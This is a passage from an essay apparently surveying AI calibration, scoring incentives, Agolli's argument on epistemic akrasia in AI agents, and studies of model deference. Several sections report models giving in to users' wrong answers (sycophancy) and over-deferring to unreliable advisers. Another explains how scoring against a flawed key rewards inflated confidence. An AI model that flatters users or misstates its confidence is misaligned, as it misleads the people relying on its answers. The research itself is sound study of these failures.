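(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.44,

and an unhedged one with probability 0.82. The average is still 70%, but the user can now tell which claims to check first.

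The same test applies to the other forms of report. A mixture with the same 90% chance of soundness for every claim is partly a blanket hedge, although the 95% and the 30% can still vary from claim to claim. The mixture would be more informative if its chance of soundness were lower for drug trials, where journals are known to leave out failed trials, than for the melting point of iron.

### How a wrong key punishes an honest report

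Even if a model can work out an honest report, training may teach it to give another. Suppose that for a certain group of claims the answer key marks "yes" 95% of the time, although only 60% are true. The developers train the model to minimize its Brier score against the key. A report of 95% has an expected loss of

0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475,

while a report of 60% has an expected loss of

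0.95 × 0.40² + 0.05 × 0.60² = 0.17.

| Reported confidence | Expected loss against the key | Expected loss against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.3625 |
| 60% | 0.1700 | 0.2400 |

The Brier score normally rewards honest reports of confidence, but here it rewards accurate predictions of the answer key. If a model somehow correctly estimated that 60% of the claims were true, its penalty for reporting 60% would be more than three times its penalty for accurately predicting the key.

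Checking a few claims against the world helps only a little. If a tenth of the training questions have independently checked answers and the model cannot distinguish them from the rest, its best report is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 91.5%. If it can distinguish them, it may learn to report 60% on those questions and 95% on the rest. Developers could instead train stated confidence only on checked questions, but the result would depend on how well that training carries over to subjects nobody has checked.

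Scoring answers only as right or wrong also encourages guessing, even when the answer key is perfect. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model that is 10% sure does better by guessing. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets* that this kind of scoring systematically rewards guessing. They add that teaching a model to say "I don't know" may lead it to withhold things it knows, while training it only on correct answers forces it to guess.

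A penalty for wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses three, and an abstention scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%. But a penalty can't correct errors in the answer key, so a model that matches the key 95% of the time would still score higher by answering than by admitting doubt.

### Keeping a conclusion that one's own assessment rejects

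A model's doubts about its reasoning can affect which conclusions it keeps, as well as what it reports. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that building an AI agent to withdraw every conclusion it judges unjustified can make it worse at correcting its mistakes.

In Agolli's main example, an agent examines a software library and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, though it finds no particular error. The warning is wrong this time, but the agent cannot know that. The agent is akratic because it still believes its conclusion even though its self-assessment, the part of it that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning.

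One remedy is a veto, under which the agent withdraws any conclusion that conflicts with its self-assessment. A ban on akrasia doesn't require this, because the agent could also end the conflict by dropping the self-assessment. On Titelbaum's view, the agent should drop it because it is misleading.

The veto has a better defense as a general policy. An agent that cannot tell accurate warnings from misleading ones must either keep all the conclusions it is warned about or drop them all. If the warnings are usually right, dropping the conclusions is better. Lasonen-Aarnio similarly argues that people could do better only if they were sensitive to errors they had failed to notice.

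Agolli replies that an AI agent might have this sensitivity, because the process that decides whether to keep a challenged conclusion could use an internal signal of sound reasoning that is unavailable to its self-assessment. As partial support, Agolli cites a finding by Orgad and colleagues. For one model on one set of questions, a probe scored 0.85 at separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.74 for the model's own judgment and 0.5 for chance.

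The argument then relies on an example in which an agent receives warnings about 1,000 conclusions, 900 from defective reasoning and 100 from sound reasoning. The agent gains one point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses one for keeping a defective one, and scores zero for dropping either. Dropping everything scores 0, and keeping everything scores 100 − 900 = −800. But if the internal signal is present for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the defective ones, an agent that keeps only the conclusions with the signal keeps 95 sound ones and 45 defective ones, and scores 95 − 45 = +50.

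The self-assessment has no access to the signal, but it can use a separate cue, such as a favorable result from a fallible check of the inference.

| | Sound | Defective |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and cue | 38 | 1 |
| Signal only | 57 | 44 |
| Cue only | 2 | 19 |
| Neither | 3 | 836 |

When the cue is present, 40 of 60 conclusions are sound, so the self-assessment approves all 60. When it is absent, only 60 of 940 are sound, so the self-assessment rejects all 940. It is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But a veto would change the outcome only for the 101 conclusions that have the signal and lack the cue, and the self-assessment is wrong about 57 of those. Imposing the veto therefore lowers the agent's score from 50 to 37. The self-assessment's high overall accuracy doesn't show that a veto would help, because the veto matters only when the self-assessment disagrees with the agent,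 and those are the cases in which it is most often wrong.

The rejected conclusions still deserve extra checking. Suppose the agent has to report the conclusions it keeps, with the same gains and losses, and can check any of them first, but each check deducts 0.2 points. Checking the 101 rejected conclusions removes the defective ones and raises their reporting score from 57 − 44 = 13 to 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Checking the 39 approved conclusions would lower their score from 37 to 30.2. The agent does best if it keeps all 140 conclusions and checks only the 101 that its self-assessment rejects.

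Agolli contrasts this agent with an auditing agent that concludes someone paid an invoice twice because two entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. The auditing agent correctly rejects the conclusion in its self-assessment but keeps it. It should drop its conclusion and the first agent should not, but nobody could tell that from the conflict alone. Training an agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could learn to approve whatever it keeps.

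Agolli's alternative is Comparative Authority. When an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, the rejection is a reason to examine the conclusion but not automatically a reason to withdraw it. The self-assessment should be able to force withdrawal only if there is evidence that this would make the agent better at telling sound reasoning from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. Designers should also let the self-assessment learn from the information that guides the agent's decisions, while preserving its independent checks. Even when the agent is right to keep a conclusion, the rejection may be a good reason to mark it as contested or delay an irreversible action.

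### The case for deference

Agolli's example depends heavily on its numbers. Following the signal beats dropping everything only if the signal is more than nine times as likely with sound conclusions as with defective ones. In the example, it is 19 times as likely. If it were present for 80% of the sound conclusions and 10% of the defective ones, the agent would score 80 − 90 = −10, and deference would be better.

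Whether the veto helps also depends on the penalty for keeping a defective conclusion. If the penalty is two points instead of one, following the signal scores 95 − 90 = 5, and adding the veto raises the score to 38 − 2 = 36. The veto is better whenever the penalty is more than about 1.3 times the gain from a sound conclusion, which is likely in medicine or security. Agolli presents the example as a possibility that depends on its stated assumptions, and acknowledges that no study has yet measured a signal of sound reasoning or shown that current systems are divided in the way the example requires.

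Another limitation matters more when the corpus is wrong. Agolli calls reasoning "sound" if it responds competently to the information it starts from, even if that information is misleading. A signal of sound reasoning could therefore have accompanied the mistaken count of 48 chromosomes in 1955. The worked example rules this out only by adding the assumption that sound conclusions are true. An outside warning may draw on facts missing from the corpus, which no signal inside the model can replace.

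*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) points out that when well-informed people disagree, both the disagreement and their reasons can be evidence. *Change My View?* (2026) recounts Kelly's objection that people who already have a peer's evidence may count it twice if they also count the peer's judgment. This objection is weaker when someone who disagrees with the model has evidence that the model lacks.

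### How models respond to a challenge

Deference is useful only if a model gives each challenge roughly the weight it deserves. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then gave it the opposite answer from a fictitious second model and stated that model's accuracy. With two options and independent errors, a Bayesian should switch only if its own confidence is lower than the second model's accuracy.

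| Stated accuracy of the adviser | A Bayesian switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% (so never) | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma often changed its answer when an adviser no more accurate than a coin toss disagreed with it. Contrary advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as is justified by Bayes' rule, and supporting advice about 1.1 times as far. The prompt also described the adviser as trained on the same data, which was a reason to give its advice even less weight.

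These results come from trials in which Gemma's first answer was hidden from it. When the answer was visible, Gemma changed it after contrary advice 39% of the time instead of 85%, and when it received no advice, its confidence was 21 points too high. GPT-4o showed both tendencies. A user could therefore get quite different confidence figures for the same claim depending on whether the model's earlier answer was still in the conversation.

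Challenges can also improve a model's answers. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, had small open models answer multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B had to reply in at most 96 tokens, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by about one point. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. In general, a challenge helps if

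accuracy before the challenge < c / (c + k),

where c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k is the share of right answers that it abandons. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the limit is about 76%, and its accuracy was 66%. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose, so the same habits could make it worse.

Lee's results also show that the signal Agolli needs may be hard to build. When Qwen3-4B replied without reasoning, adjusting its activations stopped it from abandoning right answers, but also stopped nearly all its corrections. Lee then applied the adjustment only where a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. The best classifiers had an 81% chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one, yet this approach raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points for perfect knowledge of which answers were right.

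Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) measured it in eight recent models by pushing a wrong answer or an opinion on each one for three turns. With reasoning switched off, the models gave in on 1.3% of plain facts but on 30% of logic puzzles in which refuting the user's answer required combining several clues. On these puzzles, they gave in 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve the problem and 35.5% of the time when they couldn't. Two of the models ran again with maximum reasoning, and neither gave in on any reasoning problem.

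Much of this behavior is therefore deference by a model that has no verified answer of its own, and a conciliationist might partly approve. But the user's confidence was not evidence of expertise, and repeating the wrong answer worked slightly better than adding appeals to authority or emotion. A plausible argument may have more effect. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), wrong suggestions reduced models' performance by 7% and 11% in two conditions, and by 34% when they came with a mistaken solution written by another model.

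The firmness on plain facts is less reassuring than it looks, because Yang and colleagues pressed the models to accept only wrong answers on those questions. A model that ignored every user would have scored perfectly. If talkie behaved that way, it would also ignore a user who correctly said that human cells have 46 chromosomes. A test of whether models respond well to correction would have to include questions on which the user is right and the training corpus is wrong.

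Models can also stay confident when given bad evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 science questions along with passages altered to contradict the correct evidence. Its accuracy fell from 67% with no passage to 57% with the altered ones, but its stated confidence fell only from 85% to 83%. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the figures may not describe current ones, but the comparison is a useful test of whether a model's reported confidence reflects the quality of its sources.

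### What developers ask of their models

Two large developers have published guidelines on how their models should express uncertainty. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks its Claude models to base calibrated uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies, and to disagree with experts when they have good reason to. Claude should acknowledge when it is uncertain or lacks knowledge, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution describes giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people as "epistemic cowardice". On the web page for the constitution, Anthropic calls it the final authority on the company's vision for Claude but warns that the model's behavior may fall short of it.

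OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The October 2025 version, since updated, lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists separate headings from an earlier version that told models to express uncertainty and not to be sycophantic.

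Anthropic's rule against conveying more confidence than the model has does not settle whether to report 95% or 70%. A steadfast model could follow the rule by reporting 95% and a calibrationist model by reporting 70%, because they differ over how confident the model should be. The rule against vagueness is easier to apply. Answering "a coastal city" is not cowardly if the model is unsure which city is right, but it would be if the model could name the right city but stayed vague to avoid an argument.

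The choice between the two figures matters most when a model disagrees with an official body. Suppose the body is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions of a certain kind, the two answers start out equally likely, and the model and the body make independent errors. If the model takes its reliability to be 95%, then after a disagreement it should have

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.68

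confidence in its own answer. If it uses its record of 70%, the result is 21%. Following the same guideline, it would contradict the body in the first case and defer to it in the second.

Shared errors lower the figure further. If the model learned the subject partly from the body's publications, the two might both be right 66% of the time instead of the 63% that independence implies. The model's confidence in its own answer should then be about 14%. Such a model would need a specific reason to think the body is wrong before contradicting it, such as a large trial published after the body's last statement.
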